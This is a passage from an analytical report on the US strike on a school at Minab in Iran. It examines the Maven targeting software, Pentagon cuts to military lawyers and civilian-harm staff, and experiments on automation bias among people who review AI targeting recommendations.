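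The United States and Israel chose that date. The first bombs fell on Tehran about an hour and a half before missiles reached Minab. A building on a naval base can't be moved like a missile launcher, and no public evidence suggests that this target was too urgent to check again. The original mistake also went uncorrected for years when nobody was in a hurry, so faster targeting explains, at most, why the last people who could have corrected it didn't.

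### The unreleased investigation

Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported in March that Central Command had commissioned a formal investigation. An official told CNN that the case required a body outside the command, with no ties to other agencies that might have had a role in the strike. The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, according to the CNN report carried by the television station KEYT. The official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved many layers of possible mistakes.

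That explanation is plausible for a database error that old. But it also means that an outside investigation went back to the command whose targeting it had examined, and stayed there for months. The Associated Press points out that after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. Officials told The Intercept (2026) that the few remaining staff at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence were not allowed to investigate Minab.

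The administration's public statements have been inconsistent. President Trump first blamed Iran. In the summer he told reporters he had not read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us." Admiral Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, which falls just short of an admission.

EconoTimes reports that the UN mission has published a firmer conclusion, finding reasonable grounds to regard the strike as the war crime of directing an attack at a civilian building.

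In October senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to Bloomberg's sources. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) criticized the plan. Members of Congress from both parties had asked for a fuller account. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have released the report. Until it does, outsiders can't weigh CNN's account of ignored warnings against Bloomberg's account of misplaced trust in Maven, or learn which officials had seen what.

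### Changes to Maven and to target review

Central Command changed its procedures before publication. It worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use.

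The military also added more open-source material, which could include business listings like the one where Reuters found the school. It strengthened the procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. The article gives no date for these changes, so it is unclear which were in place when US forces resumed bombing Iran in July and again around the start of September.

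These changes address the right weakness. They could help a reviewer who has no older photograph to compare, and noticing that something looks odd no longer depends entirely on a tired person. One test would be to run the new version on the Minab file as it stood in February and on a few hundred other old files whose correct answers are known. That would show whether Maven flags the school and how many sound targets it also flags, but no such results are public. If it flags half the list, staff under pressure will probably learn to dismiss the alarms, as CNN's sources say officials did before the strike.

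Better software could also deepen the habit that Bloomberg's sources described, because staff who already expected Maven to find stale intelligence now have more reason to. Some buildings will have no recent image or public listing, so the absence of a warning may mean only that Maven had nothing to compare. Reviewers need to be able to see whether a target passed the check or Maven couldn't check it.

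Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets on its own. It also cannot correct outdated information in the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a building as a probable school, someone has to get the official entry changed, or the building can appear on the next target list. The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 recorded them in a tool that also could not correct those databases.

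## Military lawyers and civilian-harm staff after the US cuts

The warnings that Palantir added to Maven after Minab will help only if someone acts on them. In US targeting, military lawyers do much of that work, along with a small staff of civilian-harm specialists since 2022. From early 2025, the Trump administration removed senior lawyers and cut the specialists by almost 90%, while Central Command was increasingly relying on Maven. If the review of targets in Iran was cursory, either the staff cuts or the reliance on Maven could have been the cause.

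### What a legal adviser checks

States that have joined the first Additional Protocol must make legal advisers available to commanders. Before a strike, the adviser works through roughly six checks.

| Check | What the adviser asks | What a summary on a screen may not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the target | Is this person a fighter, or is this object in military use now? | Whether the label was ever right, and still is |
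| Age and source of the intelligence | How old is the newest image or report, and where did it come from? | Whether three reports all repeat one informant |
| Collateral damage estimate | How many civilians would the strike harm, and is that excessive for the military gain? | Who is in the building today |
| Rules of engagement | Do the orders allow this target, this weapon and this officer's approval? | Little, if the facts about the target are right |
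| No-strike list | Is the target, or anything beside it, on the list? | Whether anyone has kept the list up to date |
| Alternatives | Would another hour, weapon or angle of attack harm fewer people? | What waiting would cost |

Software can do most of the checking against the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, because both checks compare a target with something already written down. The other four checks need facts that aren't in the summary. If the screen shows "naval facility, confirmed", the adviser has to open the photograph to see its date, or phone an analyst to ask what the confirmation was based on. An adviser with one minute per target doesn't have time for that phone call.

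The commander can strike against the legal adviser's advice, and can also refuse a strike that the adviser considers lawful. British doctrine gives a policy adviser part of the judgment about whether a lawful strike should go ahead. According to *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026), the lawyer works out whether the law allows the strike, and the policy adviser then judges whether it would be wise. Summers gives the example of a legally viable strike on an enemy commander, responsible for scores of coalition deaths, whom staff have identified in a compound in a crowded district. The policy adviser might still object that the strike would split the coalition, or lose it the help of local people who supply intelligence. No fixed rule determines whether a lawful strike should go ahead, so a program that answered every legal question correctly would not settle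 the decision.

### The removal of senior lawyers

On 21 February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired Lieutenant General Joseph Berger, the Army's top lawyer, and Lieutenant General Charles Plummer, the Air Force's. Many accounts say he fired three. But the Navy's top lawyer had already left, and the admiral doing the job in his place stayed on, according to *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025), published by Military.com. Hegseth said he wanted lawyers whose constitutional advice was sound and who would not try to be "roadblocks to anything", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?*

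Berger and Plummer ran their services' legal corps and did not sit in targeting cells. Their removal matters for target review mainly because an adviser who tells a general "no" is usually far junior and may need support from above. In *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law*, Maurer (2025) argued that institutional obstacles already prevented lawyers in tactical units from guarding against misuse of the military.

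On 11 March 2026, the twelfth day of the war on Iran, Hegseth ordered a review of all military legal offices. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported him as saying that the offices had grown bloated and had pulled judge advocates away from advising commanders in places "where seconds and minutes count". His memo, the Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), is milder than his speeches. (The Pentagon has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) The memo keeps operational law and the law of armed conflict with uniformed lawyers, moves work such as real estate and patents to civilians, and requires the services to preserve the top lawyers' independence. If the services followed it as written, more judge advocates would be free to review targets.

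In May, Hegseth created a standing panel to continue the review. He wrote that it was "not about diminishing the essential role" of the legal experts, but current and former military lawyers told Defense One (2026) they were sceptical.

The administration was lending judge advocates to the Justice Department as immigration judges and prosecutors. Ioanes (2026), in *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges*, puts the number at roughly 600, while Novelly (2026), in *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*, writes of dozens. The larger figure may count everyone used over time, and the smaller only those away at one moment. Either way, the reform was supposed to have military lawyers advising commanders, and they can't do that while they are hearing deportation cases.

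In July, Brigadier General Eric Widmar, the legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, announced that he would retire nearly a year early. He gave personal reasons, according to *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* (Rutledge, 2026).

Jones and Kinsella describe the lawyers who advise on targeting as "sidelined and fired". The firings at the top are well documented, but there is much less evidence about the lawyers who reviewed targets in Iran. None of these accounts gives the size of Central Command's targeting staff before or after the changes. Keith Scherer, a former Air Force lawyer, told Stars and Stripes that Hegseth was changing the culture by changing the kind of people the corps attracts, which would take a few rounds of recruitment. That is too slow to have affected a campaign that began a year after the firings. Fear of dismissal could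 affect lawyers sooner, but none has said publicly that it led them to approve a target in Iran.

### What happened to the civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon started its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme in August 2022, after years of heavy civilian casualties in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere. Its specialists gathered facts that a legal adviser can't get from a summary, such as who lives near a target and how people move through the area. Some worked as a "red team", an independent group that looks for reasons a plan or an identification might be wrong. Central Command placed red-team analysts in the targeting process for Operation Poseidon Archer, its strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen. General Votel, the command's former head, told NHPR (2025) that the programme was meant to inform commanders, not constrict them.

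Hegseth regarded civilian-protection work as "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality", according to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). In early 2025 he offered commanders three options: cut 65 per cent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or close the programme. Nine commanders chose the first and two refused all three. Central Command asked to keep its whole team and warned in a memo of "an increased risk of target misidentification" without it. The Army's civilian leadership disagreed with the commanders and called the programme redundant.

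Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* that staff of the two main offices learned in March 2025 that both would close. Yet Hegseth never formally ended the programme. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that he had announced no decision by April 2026, and that federal law still required both a civilian-casualty policy and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Meanwhile, the services and commands had let staff go, stopped meeting and cut off funds, partly because they did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon end.

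By the start of the Iran war, the programme had shrunk from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time, ProPublica reports. The centre went from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of September, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). In an April 2026 letter to Hegseth, eleven senators wrote that he had also removed specialists from the teams that develop targets for strikes (Office of Senator Luján, 2026).

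Central Command's civilian-harm team fell from ten people to one. Admiral Cooper confirmed this to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 14 May, according to AOL's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths cut from 10 employees*. ProPublica puts the full team at 16 and says the command considered nine the minimum it needed. The team may have had 16 posts, with only ten filled. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the command refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign, so the team may not have stayed at one person for the whole war.

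Cooper told the senators that the other nine still worked on reducing civilian casualties. If so, the command lost less expertise than one would infer from the staffing numbers, though Bloomberg reported that nobody from the team checked the Minab site. Senator Mark Kelly asked whether Cooper would restore the team if investigators found a targeting error. Cooper called the question "a hypothetical" and said he would wait for the investigation, The New York Times (2026) reported.

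The Department of War says in its annual report on civilian casualties that it takes feasible precautions to reduce harm to civilians. Its policy chief partly agreed with the inspector general but rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law, saying that reviews were already under way. The Joint Staff replied that the department's components continued to meet their legal obligations.

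The inspector general also found that the programme had been weak before the cuts. By February 2025 the department had finished none of its 11 objectives, though it had mostly completed seven. Fourteen components had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee didn't settle who was responsible for which task until December 2024. Restoring the old staff numbers would therefore not be enough to make the programme work. The Intercept (2026) reported that Wes Bryant, the centre's former chief of harm assessments, called the report a "whitewash" because he thought it played down how much the department had destroyed.

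In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff, about 35 per cent of the old total. Most commanders had chosen that size a year earlier. By August, ProPublica could report only that a partial revival might come soon. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that in September the United States sent no delegation to an allied meeting on civilian protection, held by a group it had helped to found.

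### The AI assistant for civilian-harm work

As its staff left, the centre was developing an AI assistant. The Department of War describes it as a prototype that helps staff analyse data about civilians and their surroundings during operations. It connects AskSage, an AI platform used across the Army, to the centre's library of guidance on civilian harm. But Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, presents it as a tool for speeding up assessments, which could give the impression that software now investigates whom a strike killed.

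The centre also tried the assistant inside Maven. In the XVIII Airborne Corps's 2025 Scarlet Dragon exercise, the assistant cut by 97 per cent the time civil affairs staff needed to validate information about civilians. Three Army corps then asked for improved versions.

The department gives no error rate, and validation is a check. The assistant saved staff tedious work if they had spent most of the hour searching for the right record, but if they had spent it comparing the record with other sources, they need to know whether the software made the same comparison. Nothing public shows that anyone used the assistant in the Iran campaign, or that the Pentagon meant it to replace the people who left.

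The idea behind the centre is sound. CNA (2022), a research organisation that works for the US military, argued that discussions of military AI had neglected the duty to take precautions. The centre also built a layer of civilian data for Maven's map, so that officers choosing targets could see it on the same screen. The layer could show an officer a school they would never have asked about, if somebody keeps the data current. The centre still had only nine people in July 2026.

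### What Palantir's legal function is known to do

A more ambitious use of software would be to judge whether a strike is lawful. The Guardian wrote in March 2026 that Palantir's system "uses automated reasoning to evaluate legal grounds for a strike." The article names no source for this claim, and there seems to be no other public description of the function. It then quotes David Leslie, who has watched demonstrations of military AI, but does not attribute the claim to him.

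CSIS reproduces Palantir's list of Maven's six basic capabilities, which includes target management, computer vision and generative AI but not legal evaluation. This omission doesn't disprove the Guardian's claim, because the list is not exhaustive and an officer could presumably put a legal question to a language model.

In computer science, automated reasoning means deriving conclusions from facts and rules by logic, in steps that a person can check. Such a program could report that a target lies outside every no-strike zone, that the expected harm is below the limit, and that the officer on duty has the authority to approve the strike. The Guardian may instead have meant a language model that drafts a legal opinion, and the model's reasoning would be harder to verify.

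US forces may not use the function even if it exists. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence work in Britain, told Janes that the company's system adapts to how far a military wants to automate targeting, within legal limits.

### Reviewing a legal conclusion instead of the facts

If software had written a legal opinion on the Minab school, the opinion would have started from the building's military label and concluded that an attack was lawful as long as the expected civilian harm was not excessive. A lawyer checking that reasoning would have found no legal error. To discover that the label was wrong, the lawyer would have had to check it against sources outside the opinion.

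If 20 of 1,000 target files have a false label and another 20 lack approval from a senior enough officer, a lawyer who reads only the software's legal opinions might catch all of the missing approvals and none of the false labels. The false labels are the errors that can lead to people being killed in schools. The commander would also see two opinions that the strike is lawful, one from the software and one from the lawyer, and might think they are independent when both depend on the same database entry.

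Leslie warns of "cognitive off-loading", which means leaving a machine to think a decision through. Doing part of that thinking is useful for a lawyer even when the result is routine. A lawyer who has to write "the building is in military use because..." will notice if there is no reason to give, but may not notice if the sentence arrives already finished.

Software could strengthen the review if it showed the lawyer possible problems with the evidence before its conclusions. It could flag that the newest image is seven years old, or that every report confirming the target cites the same entry. The lawyer would then spend the available minutes on the files most likely to be wrong.

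### Fewer reviewers or faster machines

CSIS says that 1,000 targets in a day is ten times what was possible before Maven, and Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank to a tenth of its size. If every target had gone to one member of that team, and each member worked ten hours a day, the average time per target would have been:

| Team | 100 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people | 60 minutes | 6 minutes |
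| One person | 6 minutes | 36 seconds |

The staff cuts and the faster pace of targeting both reduce the time available to review each target, and each makes the other's effect worse. The figures are only illustrative, because the team probably did not review every target and staff had prepared many of the first day's targets over months.

The command lost more than time. If nobody on a targeting team has the job of asking who lives next to a target, slowing the machine down won't get the question asked. Central Command predicted this problem in its memo a year before the war. Its warning deserves weight because it came from officers who wanted to carry out strikes and argued that the specialists made them more lethal, though any office tends to defend its own staff.

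Having more people doesn't guarantee a better review, either. The Israeli targeting directorate had hundreds, and one officer still spent only 20 seconds on each name. The wrong label at Minab went uncorrected while the US programme was growing. The Air Force's inspector general found that a lack of high-resolution video contributed to the mistaken Kabul strike of August 2021 (Marguiles, 2025, *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*). Extra reviewers watching the same video might have made the same mistake.

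The 2025 US campaign in Yemen is a poor test of the cuts' effects. ProPublica reports that US strikes there killed 153 civilians between March and May, most of them in two attacks. The Pentagon had already begun to dismantle its civilian-harm programme, but Central Command told The Intercept (2025) in April that its own team would keep working. Most of that team may therefore still have been in place when the deaths occurred.

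In the Iran war, the evidence against the staff cuts is stronger than the evidence against the Maven software. Central Command had said how many specialists it needed to function, and it went to war with far fewer. Nobody has published a comparable figure for how much checking Maven displaced. But the software made the shortage more dangerous, because it let commanders strike too fast for even the full team to check every target.

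Central Command's records could help separate the two causes. It already used Maven in 2024, when it had red-team analysts in the targeting process for Yemen. Investigators could compare the time spent on planned targets in 2024 and on similar ones in 2026, and how often reviewers sent targets back in each period. The comparison would be imperfect because the software improved between the two periods. If the Pentagon does restore 70 posts, it could fill them at one command after another and check whether more wrong targets are found where the specialists return. Few commands carry out many strikes, so most of that test would have to use exercises with errors planted in the files.

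Investigators would also need a reliable count of the civilians harmed. The Army had been building a database to record reports of civilian harm in a standard form. It was due for first use in October 2025, but the Army stopped funding it during the cuts. At the Senate hearing in May 2026, Cooper said the military had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals in Iran.

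## Experiments on people who review machine recommendations

Military staff may take months to learn that a target was wrong, and sometimes they never do. In an experiment, researchers already know the right answer, so they can deliberately give people wrong advice and count how many follow it. Most participants have been students, cadets or members of the public, and none was deciding on a real strike.

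### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias can lead a person to make an error of omission, which is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm, or an error of commission, which is acting on the machine's wrong output. At Minab, a reviewer who expected Maven to flag old intelligence risked an error of omission, and one who trusted its recommendation risked an error of commission.

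The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's output despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgment. Both tendencies have contributed to deaths. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) blames these partly on faulty automatic identification and partly on units that left the system on its automated settings by habit. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

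A good reviewer therefore has to accept the machine's correct recommendations and reject its wrong ones, which gets harder as the machine improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of earlier experiments, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. The Israeli officer B. similarly said that his colleagues dropped their checks because Lavender kept "getting it right".

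More accurate software can reduce the number of mistakes that get through, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch half, 50 get through. If only ten are wrong and reviewers catch none, ten get through. But in the second case the human review has prevented no mistakes, and nobody would notice if the software's accuracy began to fall.

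### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in 2022, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, which ranged from the United States, China and Russia to Sweden and Japan. Each person did the following:

1. They learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft without a time limit, and learned after each whether they were right.
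2. In each of ten further rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden.
3. An adviser then gave an answer. The researchers described it as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing and training. They decided at random whether its answer was right.
4. The person kept or changed their own answer. In some rounds, there was no advice and no chance to change.

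People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it. It was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

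The curve shows how readily people relied on AI, but not how well they judged it, because it counts a switch to the right answer the same as a switch to the wrong one. The participants were also little better than guessing at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would have given 2.5. They therefore had good reason to take advice.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment at the US Military Academy at West Point, where one of them works. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course to take part for a small amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

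| Measure | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| AI background, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Changed answer after advice from a well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer after advice from one still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
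| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last two rows contain the main result and cover only the five easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the guide. The percentages in the last row are about twice as high as those in the row above because the AI was wrong in roughly half of these rounds. They also come from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice score, AI background and trust in AI. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public. In this model, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 0.4 times the public's.

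The article gives two sets of figures for switching in general without reconciling them. The rates are 14 per cent for the cadets and 23 per cent for the public in one set, and 6.5 and 11.6 per cent in the other. In both sets, the cadets switched roughly 40 per cent less often than the public.

The cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, but the public hardly did. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group. In a separate set of questions, cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's uses but more doubtful of its accuracy. Cadets who thought AI was less accurate than humans outnumbered those who thought it was more accurate by about 7 percentage points. Among the public, those who thought AI was more accurate led by about 27 points.

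Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 per cent of the public's. They conclude that people reject correct advice more often than they accept wrong advice. These figures are probably misleading, because the researchers count people as following advice only if they switch to it. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, so about 519 of the easier rounds would have included it. The researchers analyse 516, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

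The measure of automation bias also leaves out some errors. If a cadet misidentified an aircraft and the AI then made the same mistake, the study doesn't count the error, because the cadet didn't switch answers. Suppose the AI is wrong in 100 rounds and the cadets' first answers are as accurate as they were in practice. The cadets would start out right in 77 rounds and switch to the AI's wrong answer in about eight of them. About 31 answers would end up wrong, eight because cadets deferred to the AI and 23 because they had made the same mistake themselves. For the public, the same calculation gives 66 wrong answers, 18 of them from deference. On these assumptions, teaching reviewers to identify targets well would prevent more errors than teaching them to distrust the machine.

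### Random advice on whether to kill

People deferred far more in a study where they had nothing to check the advice against. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) describe two experiments presented to participants as a drone warfare simulation. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images in sequence for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried.

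After participants answered and rated their confidence, a robot randomly agreed or disagreed with them. They then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had said it could be wrong.

| Result | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
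| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were right when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

These rates are higher than the 23 per cent in Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey, but that figure is a share of all rounds with advice, while Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements. If the advice in the survey differed from people's answers half the time, and people almost never changed an answer that matched it, the 23 per cent would be equivalent to about 46 per cent of disagreements.

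The robot's appearance made little difference. In the laboratory, a life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than one projected on a screen. Online, people changed their identification 67.9 per cent of the time when a humanlike robot disagreed, and 65.1 per cent when a plain machine showed its answer in a text box. A line of text on a targeting screen could therefore be about as persuasive as a humanlike robot.

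The participants could look at the returning image for as long as they liked, so they weren't deferring because of a deadline. But they couldn't see the symbol again, and they never learned whether an earlier answer had been right. In the laboratory, those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been 66 per cent confident in it on average, compared with 49 per cent for those who changed it. It is reasonable for someone that unsure to accept a second opinion from a better source. The online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, but they were wrong to trust its competence without any evidence of it.

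A targeting officer who has an hour to review a target but can see only the machine's summary is in much the same position. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could check the advice against a guide, which may help explain why both cadets and civilians resisted wrong advice better in those rounds.

### Cadets and moral advice

The tasks in the experiments described so far had right answers, but a judgment about proportionality often has none that everyone accepts. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues studied this kind of judgment with 62 US military cadets, who spent three months working with an adviser in a simulated command centre. The adviser, a robot for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21, helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets.

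At the end, each cadet faced an imaginary war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing all the soldiers would mean six million deaths in total, while sacrificing all the civilians would mean four million. The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest deaths, which was to sacrifice all the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The share was almost the same with the robot adviser (20 of 41) as with the human one (10 of 21), although several cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals.

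The adviser then recommended the opposite, which was to protect civilians, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answers again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original answer. About a third of all the cadets finished with a choice that protected civilians more than their first choice.

The study had no group that answered three times without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked to think again. A change is also not necessarily automation bias, since the adviser gave a reason that a cadet might sincerely accept. But these cadets twice revised a judgment about who should die, in one sitting and without learning any new facts. Tossell and colleagues recommend showing competing values side by side. A commander who sees only the case for a strike may decide differently from one who sees the cases for and against it together.

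### The US Air Force's trials of battle planning

The US Air Force has tested AI planning tools with serving personnel in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the second trial, in the summer of 2025, people and software matched weapons to targets. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, was about as accurate as the human teams and produced 30 times as many options. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

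Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that ran the trial, was more cautious. He recalled that the software took about eight seconds and the operators took 16 minutes, but said that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", as reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He gave the example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor when the weather was cloudy. He concluded that a human would have to check its plans for the foreseeable future.

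The software produced 6,000 solutions in an hour. A human reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need almost 17 hours to check them all. A working system would presumably rank the solutions and display the top few, so the reviewer would depend on the ranking and never see most of the alternatives.

In the third trial, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel worked on harder problems, such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled ship. The AI systems could generate plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best AI tool's plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their plans were viable, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account.

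Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, qualified the comparison in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. One was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background material, and the people, unlike the software, forgot some of it. The company behind the best tool had also reworked the data beforehand so that its software could read all of it. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational planning, and that generating plans is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out.

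Even with these caveats, the trial is good evidence that software can draft such plans faster and better than people who don't know the problem well. It is much weaker evidence about review, because neither account covers how often operators noticed a bad plan. With the best tool, three plans in every 100 were not viable, and operators whose own plans failed about half the time might have struggled to spot them.

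The operators' trust in the tools grew during the trial. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, initially sceptical, said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. Greater trust is more justified in a tool that is right 97 per cent of the time than in one from the second trial, whose recommendations were valid only 70 per cent of the time before a proposed fix.

The Air Force ran a follow-up in May 2026. Ohlund said early trends again showed much faster decisions and that the tools could give commanders more viable options (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). His team was still analysing the data in July. The Air Force Research Laboratory also recorded operators' performance and workload during the second DASH trial, so the military may already have some of the missing evidence.

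### What the experiments show about time pressure

The experiments provide the least evidence about time pressure, the central issue in decision compression. The aircraft task had time limits of seven and ten seconds, but the harder rounds differed in both the time limit and the amount of hidden detail, and they always came last. People in the nine-country survey switched more often in those rounds, but the cause could have been the time limit, the hidden detail or tiredness. The limit also applied to identifying the aircraft, so it mainly restricted the time people had to form their own view before the advice arrived.

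Horowitz and Kahn write that time constraints make automation bias more likely. They considered this effect well established by earlier research, so they did not set out to test it. The Air Force's third trial put its operators under time pressure but had no comparison group without it.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes a civilian exercise in which small groups of computer scientists and psychologists checked an AI system's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each. That is slightly less than the 20 seconds B. described in Gaza, though Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong.

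Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about checking selectively, such as by looking for the kinds of answer the AI tended to mark too generously or concentrating on borderline cases. Selective review can make good use of limited time if reviewers know where the system fails, but it doesn't help them catch a mistake that looks routine. The Minab school was firmly labelled as military, so it probably would not have looked like a borderline case.

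To isolate the effect of time, researchers would need to give people the same targets and the same advice, but either 20 seconds, two minutes or ten minutes to decide. They would also need to vary whether people could open the underlying evidence, because the random-advice experiments suggest that extra time helps little when people have no evidence to examine.

### How far the results apply to real targeting

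Holbrook and colleagues say that their task did not model military target identification. Their participants seemed to take the task seriously, since they were less willing to reverse an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy", but nobody's career or life depended on the result. Real stakes could make reviewers more careful, or more afraid of overruling a machine and letting a threat escape.

In most of these experiments, a person also decided alone, without a legal adviser or a second analyst. If three reviewers each followed wrong advice 18 per cent of the time, as the public did in the aircraft task, and their judgments were independent, all three would follow it only about six times in 1,000. If they all relied on the same screen and the same database entry, the figure could be close to 180 times in 1,000. The experiments measure one person's error rate, but a targeting staff's protection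 against error depends at least as much on whether its members look at different evidence.

The advisers in the aircraft and drone tasks were wrong about half the time. A system in military use should be wrong much less often, and the 2016 review suggests that people watch a more reliable system less closely. The low rates at West Point may therefore underestimate the rate for a reviewer who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row.

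The software has also changed since the nine-country survey in 2022, in which the adviser answered only "friendly" or "enemy". A current language model can supply a ranked list with fluent reasons for each item. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a criticism of one kind of military AI does not automatically apply to another. The aircraft experiments most closely resemble the work of a Maven analyst who accepts or rejects a box around a vehicle, and they reveal much less about a commander approving a list of 100 buildings.

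Some failures of review come from an organisation's instructions rather than the reviewer's psychology. Kahn and colleagues point out that an organisation is at fault if its procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Abraham's sources said that the Israeli army told them to treat Lavender's choices almost as orders. An officer with no automation bias who obeyed would have approved the same names.

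### Whether training, explanations or judging first reduce deference

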